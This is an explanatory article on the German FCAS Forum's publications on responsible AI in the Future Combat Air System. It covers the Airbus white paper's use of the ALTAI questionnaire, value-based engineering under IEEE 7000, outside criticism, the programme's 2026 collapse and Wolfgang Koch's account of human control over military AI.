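# FCAS Forum publications and Wolfgang Koch's writing on responsible military AI

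## What is the FCAS Forum, and what has it published?

The FCAS Forum is a German group of experts that the aircraft manufacturer Airbus and the research institute Fraunhofer FKIE set up in 2019. Its task was to discuss ethical and legal limits for the Future Combat Air System, a planned European network of crewed jets, drones and shared data. Its German name is AG Technikverantwortung, roughly "working group on responsibility for technology". Its members have published minutes, articles and a white paper, most of them about how engineers can build artificial intelligence (AI) into a weapon system and still leave people in charge of the use of force. Wolfgang Koch, one of the group's two chairs, has also developed a fuller theory of how machines should assist soldiers.

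### The aircraft programme and its vocabulary

France and Germany started the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined two years later. It was to replace the French Rafale and the Eurofighter, which Germany and Spain fly, from about 2040. In their April 2020 article *Defence and responsibility*, Keisinger and Koch describe a "system of systems" with a new crewed fighter at its centre. Uncrewed aircraft called remote carriers fly alongside the fighter, protect its pilot and support the attack. A data network called the combat cloud links all of these aircraft and gives everyone in a mission the relevant information in real time. In *The Restructuring of FCAS* (2026), Emil Archambault of the German Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, explains that the three countries divided the joint work into seven packages, which also covered the engine, sensors, stealth and simulation.

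A mission with that many sensors produces more data than a pilot can sort by hand. The Forum's engineers therefore looked to AI for help with the targeting cycle, the sequence in which a force finds a possible target, fixes its position, tracks it, selects a weapon, attacks and assesses the result. Software can do parts of this much faster than people, such as picking vehicles out of a stream of images and sorting them by type. Whether anyone may then fire depends on the rules of engagement, the orders that define when, how and against whom a force may use weapons.

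Writers on military AI usually describe the human role by its place in a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, a person decides on each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the machine has started. Diplomats negotiating on autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva often use the broader phrase "meaningful human control" but have not agreed on what it requires.

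### Founders and members

The group first met on 26 September 2019 in Bad Aibling, Bavaria. Koch presented the idea with Florian Keisinger, a historian who runs the FCAS campaign at Airbus, and Yvonne Hofstetter, a lawyer and software entrepreneur. Talks on geopolitics, international law and ethics followed, according to the agenda in the FCAS Forum's *Topics & Protocols*. The group launched publicly on 14 May 2020 with an online panel discussion. Janes' *Airbus launches ethics panel for FCAS/SCAF technologies* reported that the panel had 17 experts and would last as long as the programme.

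The guest lists are broad for a defence project. The defence ministry sent its head of FCAS and several lawyers and planners, and the Foreign Office sent officials who work on arms control. Bruno Kahl, then president of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, came twice. Ansgar Rieks, deputy chief of the air force, attended too. Guests from universities and institutes included the international lawyer Helmut Aust, the political scientist Frank Sauer and the arms control researcher Anja Dahlmann. Three foundations close to political parties took part: the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (Christian Democrats), the Heinrich Böll Foundation (Greens) and the Friedrich Naumann Foundation (Free Democrats). The novelist Nora Bossong and two theologians, Ellen Ueberschär and the former military chaplain Hartwig von Schubert, also attended.

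Koch is a physicist, a professor of computer science at the University of Bonn and chief scientist of Fraunhofer FKIE. His field is sensor data fusion, which combines readings from many sensors into one picture of a situation.

### The publications

The minutes make up the largest part of the record. Besides the founding session and the launch, the FCAS Forum lists five working meetings:

| Date | Main subjects |
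|---|---|
| 2 October 2020 | Threats expected by 2040; conscience and conflict; building values into systems; relations with France and Spain |
| 30 April 2021 | The Airbus engineers' white paper; first sketch of a demonstrator |
| 1 October 2021 | UN talks on autonomous weapons; a scenario for the demonstrator |
| 28 October 2022 | Humanitarian law in software; the demonstrator; the standard IEEE 7000 |
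| 31 March 2023 | Military threats after Russia's attack on Ukraine; the demonstrator; IEEE 7000 |

The demonstrator is a simulation in which a user identifies military vehicles with the help of AI. IEEE 7000 is an engineering standard for turning people's values into system requirements.

The white paper, *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, is the most technical text. Airbus engineers wrote it and presented it in April 2021. They had applied a European questionnaire on trustworthy AI to several planned uses of AI in the targeting cycle, according to the FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting* (2021).

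The FCAS Forum set out its common view in *Ethics of defence*, which the newspaper *Behörden Spiegel* printed in November 2020. Eighteen members are named beneath it, including three Airbus employees and the general then in charge of FCAS at the defence ministry. The members take automation as given, writing that a European system without a great deal of it would be ineffective "and thus pointless". They ask how "an automated decision remains a human decision" and which tasks engineers must permanently reserve for people.

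Smaller groups of members wrote opinion pieces. In 2020 Keisinger and Koch published in *Behörden Spiegel* and the trade journal *Wehrtechnik*. In one of the *Wehrtechnik* articles, Keisinger and Koch (2020) write that the public in the partner countries holds different, sometimes opposite, views on ethics, operational readiness and exports. Bossong, Rieks and Koch called for "a European way" of using AI in defence in the daily *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. Their article probably appeared on 31 January 2022, the date Koch and Grohs (2023) give in *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS* for the group's appearance in that newspaper. The FCAS Forum's *Articles & Interviews* also includes several interviews, a statement by the defence ministry and a reflection on conflict by the Catholic military bishop, Franz-Josef Overbeck. Many participants also contributed to a Konrad Adenauer Foundation anthology,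 *Bundeswehr der Zukunft: Verantwortung und KI* ("Armed forces of the future: responsibility and AI"), which the group discussed at its meeting in March 2023.

Unlike the rest, Kahl's threat analysis hardly touches on ethics. Kahl gave it as a talk in October 2020, and the text is in the FCAS Forum's *Protocol of the working-group on the responsible use of technologies* (2020). Kahl expected a less orderly world in which state, semi-state and private fighters mix, more of the fighting takes place in cities, and soldiers find it harder to tell friend from foe. Sensors and networks would replace the old "fog of war" with a "glass battlefield". Kahl said that in Russia, power politics was taking priority over moral and legal considerations. China would remain a mainly regional military power until 2040, but by then countries bordering NATO might have its exported combat aircraft and air defences.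 Someone asked afterwards whether Russia and China had ethical debates of this kind, and was told that they did not and that their priority was "survival".

That answer matters for everything the Forum wrote later because it supplies the premise that opponents will automate without much restraint. The war in Ukraine cast some doubt on this picture. At the March 2023 meeting, the retired US general Ben Hodges argued that soldiers fight better under ethical guidelines, which supported the group's aims. The FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023) also records his thesis that simple new technologies, used in new ways, threaten sophisticated older ones, a less welcome argument for the planners of an expensive jet.

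### A "European way"

The FCAS Forum's members agree that Europe should use AI in air combat, because its air forces would otherwise lose to opponents who do, and that the system should stay under human control, because only people can answer for killing. Two of the organisers, Keisinger and Koch, also expected civilian AI to benefit from proof that engineers can use it responsibly in a weapon. Dirk Hoke, then chief executive of Airbus Defence and Space, said in the forum's *Interview with Prof. Reimund Neugebauer, President of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, and Dirk Hoke* that FCAS would have to be sold abroad to pay for itself, so its makers needed to know everyone's requirements early.

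Participants agree less on what human control means. Thomas Grohs, the chief architect of FCAS at Airbus, told the October 2020 meeting that the operator would stay in the loop and software would only support the decision. Bishop Overbeck feared that a human decision-maker could "easily disappear behind an autonomous system", and said that nobody would feel responsible any more if full autonomy ever came.

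Keisinger and Koch allow more. They call responsibility a more fundamental principle than a human in or on the loop. They accept automated defence where people react too slowly or face too much data, provided that people set the rules and that users can judge whether those rules suit the mission and know the system well enough to trust it. But in the same article they cite the 2016 Military Aviation Strategy, which requires a human operator to control any use of weapons. The two positions are consistent only if writing the rules and deciding to switch the system on count as control, which many supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would not accept.

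### How independent was the panel?

Fraunhofer FKIE announced the group as an "independent panel of experts". Members received no fee and answered only to their conscience. Keisinger and Koch wrote that nobody had to adapt their views to the interests of the organisers or their own employer, and that the format depended on criticism.

The founders had a large stake in the outcome. Airbus was the main German contractor for FCAS, and Neugebauer, the president of the Fraunhofer society, said in the joint interview that its defence institutes had already become part of the industrial consortium. *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*, published by Fraunhofer FKIE, states that Airbus later hired the forum's other founder, Fraunhofer FKIE, and a smaller firm, DMI Solutions, to build the demonstrator, which was the group's main practical project. Hoke said the founders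 wanted the relevant people from the ministries as members and then invited experts from foundations, universities and think tanks. The guest lists include peace researchers and arms control officials, but no representative of an organisation that campaigns against FCAS.

Participants disagreed openly at times. In April 2021 one objected that the questionnaire behind the white paper was so general that it would fit Facebook just as well. In October 2020 the information systems researcher Sarah Spiekermann asked whether FCAS was about protection or about power, and was told that both were needed. The minute-takers named those who gave talks but mostly left out the names of those who spoke in discussion. Readers can therefore seldom tell whether an objection to Airbus's method came from a fighter pilot, an arms control official or an Airbus engineer, though the difference matters. The group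 could advise on how to build FCAS responsibly, but it had no power to stop or change anything, and whether Germany should build FCAS at all was not on any agenda.

### The missing partners

The FCAS Forum is a German panel and could not settle the design of a system that Germany was to share with France and Spain. Its members knew this, and in October 2020 they noted that, on the engineering side, there was no official exchange on ethics with either country.

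At the same meeting the diplomat John Reyels compared France with Germany. He said the French are less suspicious of technology, and that their government aimed to make France one of the top five AI nations and planned to spend €100 million on AI for its armed forces between 2019 and 2025. In his account, the French military has never lost its prestige, and the French have nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and regard intervention abroad as a duty. French society saw nuclear arms as protection during the Cold War, while in Germany the nuclear debate of the 1980s had a lasting effect on politics. The French forces hold to human control as a basic principle, and their minister, Florence Parly, had promised that the Terminator would not parade on 14 July. Reyels saw this principle as common ground with Germany, along with the fact that both countries codify their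 law.

Reyels said Germany should offer guidelines rather than binding rules, avoid burdening its partners with its domestic disputes, and point out that built-in legal compliance might help exports. Other participants added that France had its own ethics committee, which drew about 80 per cent of its members from the defence ministry and was so far hardly visible to outsiders. They also said the two governments' positions in the Geneva talks had hardened.

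The FCAS Forum planned to bring in French and Spanish participants in October 2021. One Spanish officer came, Colonel Luis Villar, who headed his ministry's FCAS office. No French official appears on any of the Forum's lists. The "European way" therefore remained a German proposal, and France, which would have led the work on the fighter, never publicly took part in drafting it.

### Outside criticism and the organisers' answer

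The fullest outside criticism comes from Christoph Marischka of the Informationsstelle Militarisierung, an anti-militarist research association in Tübingen. In *Luftkampfsystem FCAS*, Marischka (2023) accepts that the group's members seriously want to keep people in decisions about lethal force and to guarantee this through design, but doubts that they can prevail. Human confirmation takes time, which is a tactical disadvantage, and Marischka questions why France and Spain would accept a design that rival aircraft could beat and foreign buyers might refuse. Marischka also argues that the group largely ignored the growing autonomy of electronic warfare, although France wanted the fighter to carry nuclear weapons, and barely discussed whether a person must approve attacks on uncrewed enemy systems.

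Marischka also argues that the group works towards a very wide definition of responsible human control and a very narrow one of lethal autonomous weapons, and so probably does a disservice to those trying to regulate such weapons. The evidence is the newspaper article in which Bossong, Rieks and Koch called the term "autonomous weapon systems" deliberately misleading and a politically charged slogan. This is consistent with what Keisinger and Koch had written about automated defence, but less so with the views of some other members. Isabel Sarasin of the Foreign Office, for example, said in the FCAS Forum's *Experts panel* that one reason she attended was that the ministry wants common global standards for autonomous functions in weapons. The charge is fair to the group's most active authors but too broad to apply to all its members.

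The founders came close to saying that the panel serves to legitimise the programme, though Marischka does not put it that way. Hoke was certain that a project of some 20 years "would be hard to implement today without any social discourse". Neugebauer called trustworthiness and human accountability conditions for social acceptance and for sales. The founders respond that arguing with critics early and in public is the right way to spend taxpayers' money on a weapon, and that published minutes and unpaid members keep the argument honest. A company can want public consent and still mean what it promises. A better test would be whether Airbus followed the group's advice when doing so cost it money or reduced performance, but the published texts contain no such case.

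### The end of the joint fighter

Marischka's question about France was never answered, because the fighter project failed for other reasons. On 8 June 2026 German officials announced that Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron had abandoned it. Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault had fought for years over leadership and shares of the work. The air forces also wanted different aircraft, because France, unlike Germany, needed a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier. Archambault mostly blames the governments, which had still not settled such basic requirements nine years after the project began.

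Space War's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* reports that a German official told the news agency AFP that the "actual core of FCAS", a "nervous system" linking aircraft and drones, would continue as a European system. If so, the surviving part is the one the Forum cared about most, since its members wrote far more about data, target recognition and decisions than about the airframe. But a European source told Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, that the combat cloud and the other remaining systems would keep the FCAS name to save face, and Rinke judged the compromise mainly symbolic. Archambault considers talk of continuing parts of the old programme "illusory" because its contracts had expired or were about to, and any new work would need new goals and perhaps new teams.

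Within days, Airbus and seven other companies formed a German consortium, "Team Gen 6", to build a replacement, according to Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*. Michael Schoellhorn, the Airbus manager who spoke for the plan, had opened the Forum's meeting in March 2023. As of 23 October 2026, the German government had still not chosen a partner, according to Linnemann's *Schweden oder Briten* (2026), although defence ministry officials reportedly preferred building a new jet with Sweden and Spain to joining the programme of Britain, Italy and Japan.

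The Forum has been silent through all of this. Its founders had promised two meetings a year, but in July 2026 the last meeting listed on its website was still the one on 31 March 2023. In May, the newest item on the home page was the minutes of that meeting. The site had no notice that the group had dissolved.

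## How did the Forum's authors try to turn ethical principles into design requirements?

The Airbus engineers checked which questions in the European questionnaire on trustworthy AI made sense for a combat aircraft. Sarah Spiekermann, who spoke to the group in October 2020, wanted engineers to start with the people a system affects and derive the software's requirements from what those people value. By the group's last recorded meeting, in March 2023, neither method had led to a published list of requirements for FCAS.

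### The white paper's question and definitions

Nine Airbus employees, including Azzano, Boria and Keisinger, organised themselves to write the white paper, and the published text is a short version of a much longer one. *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS* asks how the ethical and legal implications of military AI will affect "the technical implementation" of FCAS. Engineers can work on this question, which is narrower than whether such a system is right.

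They offer two definitions of AI. The textbook definition is a system that acts or thinks in a human or a rational way. The European Defence Agency, an EU body, defines AI as algorithms that choose among many options to reach a goal, adapt to circumstances and learn from data. They use "autonomy" to mean a high degree of automation, measured on graded scales like those for self-driving cars, rather than self-government in the philosophical sense.

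Such a scale has no obvious point at which a system becomes an autonomous weapon. This fits the authors' view that lethal autonomous weapons cannot be defined unambiguously and are therefore hard to ban. But it does not follow that they are hard to ban, since laws often set cutoffs on a continuous scale, as speed limits do.

### Eight uses of AI

The authors picked eight uses of AI that they considered representative, and gave a first opinion on how sensitive each one is.

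| Use case | What the AI would do | First opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Mission planning and execution | Plan a mission beforehand and replan it in flight | Could become critical |
| Target detection, recognition and identification | Find and identify possible targets early in the targeting cycle | Could become critical |
| Situational awareness | Build one digital picture for operators and automated functions | Could become critical |
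| Guidance, navigation and control | Steer swarms of aircraft | Could become critical |
| Threat assessment and aiming analysis | Analyse threats and aim weapons | Could become critical |
| Cyber security and resilience | Spot anomalies and hostile activity in networks | Relatively uncritical |
| Operator training | Help to train the people who use the system | Relatively uncritical |
| Reduced life-cycle cost | Analyse production, maintenance and logistics data | Relatively uncritical |

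"Could become critical" means that trouble may follow if someone misuses the function or if human control does not limit it enough. The authors do not rank these five uses, and they warn that the uses cannot be strictly divided into black and white because they depend on each other. As they describe it, mission planning software may read the digital situation picture directly, so a mistaken identification could affect a plan before anyone has looked at it. By the same reasoning, the "uncritical" uses are worth re-examining too. A training system, for example, influences how far pilots will later trust the software in combat.

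### The questionnaire and the test

The questionnaire is the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which the European Commission's expert group on AI developed between 2018 and 2020. The group had 52 members, including one from Airbus. Its guidelines start from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Azzano and colleagues repeat the second principle, that AI should neither cause nor worsen harm, but do not explain how a weapon could satisfy it.

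Seven requirements give the principles more detail:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The first version of the list broke these down into 131 questions. The FCAS Forum's slides for the April 2021 meeting, *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021), show a few of them. They include whether the developers keep surveying users to see if they understand the system's decisions, and whether independent third parties can audit the system.

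The authors tested the list on only one use, target detection, recognition and identification, and applied only the chapters on transparency and accountability. They found about 90 per cent of the questions in those chapters "totally applicable". The test covered two of the 56 possible combinations of eight uses and seven requirements.

The paper's opening summary nevertheless reports "full applicability of ALTAI". Even the tested chapters do not support that, and the 90 per cent result cannot be extended to the other five. The questions on privacy and discrimination were written for civilian products. Robustness is a more demanding requirement in war, where an opponent is trying to fool the system. The chapters left for later included human oversight, the subject the Forum cared about most. The slides stated more accurately that "ALTAI was partially applied". Carron (2021) used the same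 words in *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* when he presented the work at a French conference that June.

Even a question that applies can be too general for an engineer to build from. The question about independent audits clearly applies to target recognition, but to turn it into a requirement, someone must decide which events the aircraft records, how long it keeps the records, and which outsiders may read the secret data of three countries. Azzano and colleagues wrote comments and recommendations for every question they tested, but the published version includes none of them.

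Other passages of the white paper come closer to requirements, and they apply whether or not the questionnaire has been filled in. The authors want people to be able to set the system's operating limits in space and time and adapt them to each mission and its rules of engagement. Users should understand how much responsibility they carry for every decision. Developers should follow established aviation practice by verifying and validating the system and analysing how it could fail. The authors also want meaningful human control at "cardinal design points", with a person either in or on the loop, but they do not identify those points.

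### The risks the engineers listed

The paper ends with open problems, some of which engineers can tackle. Algorithms may be biased, and fairly traditional espionage and deception can mislead even very good ones. Designers must also decide what an uncrewed aircraft does when it loses its data link, how an armed one returns, and how it handles a target that appears unexpectedly.

The remaining risks extend beyond the aircraft. Political leaders may give AI analyses too much authority. Using logic that nobody can follow, complex AI may predict events or even determine in advance which scenarios people consider. Faster decisions may also escalate a fight, because each side sees its opportunity to act disappearing.

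The last risk is awkward for the project because, according to the paper, customers expect FCAS to speed up decisions. The paper does not say how to weigh the military gain from speed against the danger. A questionnaire about a single system would hardly help, because the danger comes from how two forces react to each other.

Azzano and colleagues call for a "conservative attitude" to autonomy in weapons. They also expect the system's sub-functions to become more autonomous "almost inevitably", while an informed and accountable person controls the whole system.

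### What the Forum's members objected to

The participant who said in April 2021 that ALTAI would suit Facebook just as well concluded that nobody could derive "ethics by design" from it. This person wanted the group to go through the individual uses in detail with the pilots and other operators, and to produce clear requirements that engineers would receive as standards, in a kind of "ethics roadmap". The white paper had gone part of the way by proposing that operational as well as engineering teams use the questionnaire, but all nine of its authors worked for the manufacturer.

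The FCAS Forum's minutes record other doubts. One participant pointed out that researchers such as the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons had already used scenarios to study the subject in more depth. Another expected at least two major leaps in technology before FCAS entered service. AI would also be spread across the fighter, the remote carriers and the combat cloud, so even a thorough assessment of a single function would not be enough, and ethical design had to be a process with several stages.

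### Value-based engineering, step by step

Spiekermann (2021), in *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, raises a more basic objection to value lists, arguing that they direct designers' attention to the wrong things. In a student exercise in Vienna, one group received a list of values before judging an app that would track older customers in a fashion shop. It named privacy as the main ethical issue. A second group, which had no list, visited the shop and learned from talking to customers that they cared most about getting help. The exercise shows what talking to users can add, but it cannot show that the list caused the difference, because only the second group visited the shop and talked to customers.

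Spiekermann's alternative, value-based engineering, became the standard IEEE 7000 in 2021. She was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, and much of the evidence in its favour comes from her own institute. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) describes how the method works.

A team first writes down what the system will do, in what surroundings, and whom it will affect directly or indirectly. A "value lead", who knows both ethics and engineering, guides the work. In October 2020 Spiekermann told the Forum to involve people companies sometimes prefer to leave out, and to choose partners the builders could still control in future.

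The team and a broad group of stakeholders then answer three questions drawn from moral philosophy. What good and bad effects would the system have if people used it widely? How would it change the character of the people it affects over time? Which personal principles does it affect that the team wants to preserve in society?

Each participant in three case studies named 16 to 19 values on average, and students found 54 possible harms and 63 benefits for one telemedicine start-up. Spiekermann told the Forum to expect up to 200 values. The team groups these values under "core values" such as privacy, each with more specific qualities such as informed consent, and draws on law and philosophy to fill any gaps.

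Managers and stakeholders next rank the core values. They ask, among other things, whether the system is good for society, whether it uses people merely as a means, and whether the managers can take personal responsibility for the ranking. Legal requirements can change the ranking. The shop's customers may put help above privacy, for example, but data protection law can require privacy to be ranked higher.

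The managers may also decide at this point not to build the system. *Value-Based Engineering und Standardisierung von KI im Bereich Verteidigung* (Koch 2023) lists "willingness to renounce investment" among the ten principles Koch showed the Forum. The group was least able to follow this principle, since it had no say in whether to build FCAS.

The team records its choices in a register and writes an "ethical value requirement" for each quality. For informed consent, the requirement might be that users can agree easily, with instantly accessible information that a layperson understands. Some requirements concern the organisation. For example, a shop that gives customers a help button must employ enough staff to respond. For technical requirements, engineers ask what could prevent the system from meeting them and design a safeguard against each threat. Where health or security is at stake,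 they also estimate how likely and serious each threat is and document the risk that remains. The team numbers every link in the register so that an auditor can trace a line of the specification back to the value behind it.

The Forum published no such chain for FCAS, but a hypothetical one could start with the protection of civilians as its core value. One quality supporting that value might be that pilots notice when an identification is uncertain. The requirement would be a warning whenever confidence in an identification falls below an agreed level. One threat is that the software could misidentify a disguised lorry as a missile launcher with high confidence, so that no warning appears. The safeguard could be a comparison with a second type of sensor, which an engineer can build and test.

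### Cost, culture and a civilian standard

The FCAS Forum's members had doubts about this method too. Some accepted that any culture could follow the procedure but expected different cultures to arrive at very different values. One thought it would only produce another "industry list" and that virtues would be a steadier basis because values change so quickly. Others asked how it would fit a programme short of time and money.

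Supporters replied that a team should repeat the process, record its decisions in the register and set new priorities when events prove it wrong. They admitted that financial markets reward low cost more than quality. The register works well against forgetfulness and evasion, but it does not help much if France and Germany rank the same values differently, because it documents the disagreement without settling it. A more practical suggestion from the same meeting was for the countries to try to agree on a list of values for one critical component.

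The method is demanding, as its authors acknowledge. The technology chief of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, told Spiekermann that it would change 80 to 85 per cent of how one designs a system, but that he would use it again. Managers are less willing to change course once they have fixed a product's purpose, and a company may have to give up suppliers that refuse to open their systems to inspection. The governments had set the purpose of FCAS years earlier, and Airbus could not simply replace Dassault.

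People within a single army also disagree about values. *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"* (Hofstetter and Verbovszky, 2023) describes the use of IEEE 7000 in GhostPlay, a German project on AI for fast military decisions. Hofstetter, who had helped launch the Forum, was GhostPlay's value lead. The project interviewed ten officers about *Innere Führung*, the code that treats German soldiers as citizens in uniform with a duty to their conscience. Their ideas varied widely. A general remarked that other people would call it ethical "when we win and the others lose". Another interviewee said forces win by working at machine speed, which means taking the human out.

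The study acknowledges that its ten interviews are too few to represent the armed forces. It attributes the engineers' difficulties largely to imprecise language about values. But the officer who wants to remove the human states his view clearly, and more precise language would not resolve his disagreement with a colleague who wants a person to decide.

The Forum also doubted whether a civilian standard would suit a weapon. According to the FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022), participants noted that IEEE 7000 "may not be fully applicable" and that many standards in the same series are irrelevant to FCAS. They considered helping to write a new one, an "IEEE-700x". In March 2023 the group heard reasons why IEEE 7000 might not fit, but the FCAS Forum's minutes do not record them.

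Koch's slides for that session suggest part of the explanation. To certify a product, developers must show that it meets its specification, but they can rarely specify in detail how a learning system should behave, and its results are hard to interpret. Koch therefore expected authorities to certify mainly the development process. These problems affect civilian AI just as much, so they do not explain what is special about a weapon. Grohs and Koch (2023) raised another possibility on the same day when they asked, in *Ethics by Design fuer FCAS*, whether the group's demonstrator could serve as a "value elicitation process".

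### Two papers from 2025

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) combines the two methods. Its authors include Carron and Hofstetter, so its support for the Forum's ideas is not independent. It criticises the usual lists for omitting values that matter in defence, such as proportionality, self-protection and peacekeeping. It credits ALTAI and the Airbus paper with "commendable in-roads" but calls for a version made for defence. It argues that a self-assessment does not tell a team what to change to raise its score from two out of five to four. AI4DEF, an EU-funded project, has worked on a military version of ALTAI.

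The agency's paper recommends value-based engineering for all systems, with a named and certified value lead in charge throughout. It adds a procedure for judging individual uses of AI: choose the characteristics that matter, describe how forces will use the system, list the good and bad effects, and decide whether the balance is acceptable. This procedure would have given the Airbus engineers a way to compare their eight uses.

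Yet the same paper recommends that designers follow the seven general requirements whose limits it has just explained. One recommendation is that people of any age or ability should be able to use AI products, which makes sense for a public website but is odd for a weapon. The paper also acknowledges that good measures of ethical design are scarce, so a certified value lead would still have few ways to measure success.

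*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), from HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, shows what a user would see on the screen, which the Airbus paper did not. HENSOLDT makes military sensors, and IOSB is a sister institute of Koch's. Their staff derived five principles from American, NATO and British work: traceability, proportionality, governability, responsibility and reliability. They then applied these principles to cases involving a submarine, a military camp and a city.

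On the submarine, software examines a ship through the periscope but cannot identify it. It gives 28 per cent to a training ship, which counts as civilian, and 20 per cent to a patrol boat. A warning tells the officer that a mistake could harm either the submarine or civilians. Coloured overlays mark the parts of the image that influenced each answer. The officer zooms in on the part that looked military and sees that it is a whaler's harpoon. The submarine dives to avoid a collision, and the software has logged each confirmation.

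This is much closer to a specification than any answer to ALTAI. It turns traceability into the overlay and the log, and reliability into a low-confidence warning. But the authors chose the picture of the whaler for this example, the screens are sketches, and no officers tried them. The warning also appears only when the software's confidence is low, and image classifiers can assign very high confidence to objects unlike any in their training data.

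In the city scenario, a chat assistant tells the operator whether a vehicle is an "eligible target" under the rules of engagement. It rules out a vehicle beside a school and clears a convoy once the convoy has left a bridge. The operator approves the convoy as a target, and HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB count this as a human decision. They concede that the assistant may give bad advice if it retrieves outdated or incorrect documents. The log would record the operator's click, but not whether he had checked the rule himself.

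## What does Wolfgang Koch think responsible control of military AI requires?

Koch, the Forum's co-chair, has written papers and essays since 2020 on what an operator needs to approve a machine's suggestion responsibly. He bases his argument on a view of what a person is. He holds that people may leave even some combat decisions to machines, provided they knew the machines' limits when they chose to use them and a particular person answers for the result.

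### Something and somebody

Koch distinguishes "something" from "somebody". He regards machines as things, however advanced they become, and holds that only persons perceive intelligently and act responsibly. In a December 2021 essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, he draws on the German philosopher Robert Spaemann, who followed Aristotle in holding that natural things carry their purpose within themselves. The purpose of an artificial thing lies in the person who makes or uses it. A hawk hunts to live, but a missile has no aims of its own, so explaining why it hit a house means asking what the people who made or used it intended.

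*Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems* (Koch, 2022) suggests reading AI as "artificial instinct", a phrase from the science fiction writer Stanisław Lem, who thought a wasp probably had enough nerve cells to steer a truck. On this view, no machine can behave morally or immorally. Koch calls a system "good" if it encourages acceptable and efficient use, and "evil" if it makes irresponsible use easy.

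Opponents of autonomous weapons can accept nearly all of this argument. It explains why nobody can blame a machine, but not how much a person may delegate to one. Many would conclude from it that a machine should never select people to kill, but Koch argues that engineers should build machines that extend what people can see and do.

### Four kinds of assistance

Cognitive assistance helps people perceive. For example, software might combine one drone's blurred image of an air defence unit with a radar signal picked up by another drone to estimate the unit's type and position. Volitive assistance carries out what people have decided. If a commander orders the drones to search a valley, the software plans their routes, points their sensors and manages the data links. Koch (2021) considers both "inevitable" for armed forces that want superior information, command and firepower.

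Software may display vehicles that do not exist, miss real ones, or pass on false data from a sensor the enemy has taken over. Users may trust it blindly or ignore it altogether. Koch therefore adds reflective assistance, which helps users question what they see. An operator who doubts that a vehicle is a missile launcher could enlarge the image, see which parts of it led the software to its answer, and find out which sensor "tipped the scales".

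Normative assistance software checks a commander's choices against the rules, above all the rules of engagement, and warns the commander at once if a chosen attack would break them. Koch imagines "synthetic legal advisors" for rules too complex to look up in battle, though he accepts that software cannot yet make some legal judgements.

The scheme defines a person's awareness as "true" if it matches the actual situation, and a choice as "good" if it matches the norms. The second definition is narrower than Koch's own account of responsibility, which includes the willingness to act well when rules are missing or contradict each other, where a rule checker can't help. In a 2024 interview in Ethics and Armed Forces, *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*, he mentioned a German law that set rules for shooting down hijacked aircraft. The Constitutional Court struck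 those rules down in 2006, and Koch tentatively reads the ruling as a ban on turning such choices into algorithms. Rieks, the former deputy chief of the air force, wondered whether an algorithm that many experts had helped to write might be better than one "sometimes volatile" person.

### AI in the Box

Koch wants engineers to confine learned models, such as neural networks that recognise vehicles, within model-based reasoning, an arrangement he calls "AI in the Box". A learned model stores what it has learned in a huge number of numerical values that nobody can interpret directly, whereas model-based algorithms work from explicit assumptions, such as how fast a lorry can drive and how large a radar's errors usually are. If a network's output showed a launcher moving ten kilometres in a minute, the surrounding model would reject it. The model would not catch a bus that the network had mistaken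 for a launcher, because a launcher could plausibly move at the same speed.

In his contribution to *Künstlich-intelligente Maschinen* (Färber, Singer et al., 2022), a collection for German lawyers, Koch adds that developers must prove that a system behaves predictably and that its performance declines gradually when something fails. He does not expect full transparency. In the interview, he compares the user to a hunter who cannot see into his dog's mind but knows from training and familiarity how to work with it.

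By then Koch was less committed to a box of rules. He recalled that an AI had beaten a master of the board game Go with an unexpected move, and said that such a box would have "gambled away the victory". With swarms of drones, he thought, "you have to let the AI off the leash". Rieks, who had once headed Germany's military aviation authority, objected that a system whose behaviour is not fixed in advance goes against every certification principle in aviation. He saw only one solution, a "limiting box" that stops the AI wherever it does something it should not.

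Rieks has the better argument. The surprising move in Go was legal, so a box that enforced only the game's rules would have allowed it, and Go has no bystanders to harm.

### Who answers, for whom and before whom

Koch traces the word "responsibility" to the courtroom, where a judge asks questions and a person has to respond. He analyses it with three questions:

- **Who bears it?** Researchers, developers and the officials who certify a weapon bear it, as well as those who plan and carry out the mission.
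- **For whom?** Persons bear it for other persons, in a relationship of care and trust that looks ahead.
- **Before whom?** They bear it before a personal authority, who judges them afterwards and to whom they must justify themselves.

If the software mistakes a bus for a launcher and an operator approves the attack, the operator and the commander may have to answer for it, both in court and to their own consciences. So may an engineer who knew of the weakness and an official who certified the system anyway. All four owed care to the passengers, and the engineer and the official also owed it to the operator who relied on their work.

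Koch wants every design to guarantee a responsible "somebody", but that one person can be hard to find. Rieks said that in aviation it was sometimes extremely hard to assign responsibility to a single point, and that the industry solved this with very reliable parts and insurance for the remaining risk. Insurance can pay a victim's family, but the judge would still have nobody to question. Koch considers liability for damage insufficient, especially in military operations.

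He also distinguishes between digital ethics, digital ethos and digital morality. Digital ethics is theoretical reflection on right decisions in using AI, such as whether a commander may delegate an attack to software. Digital ethos is the attitude of those who decide, such as the habit of doubting a confident answer. Digital morality consists of concrete guidelines, such as a written instruction to check a second sensor.

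### The conscientious soldier

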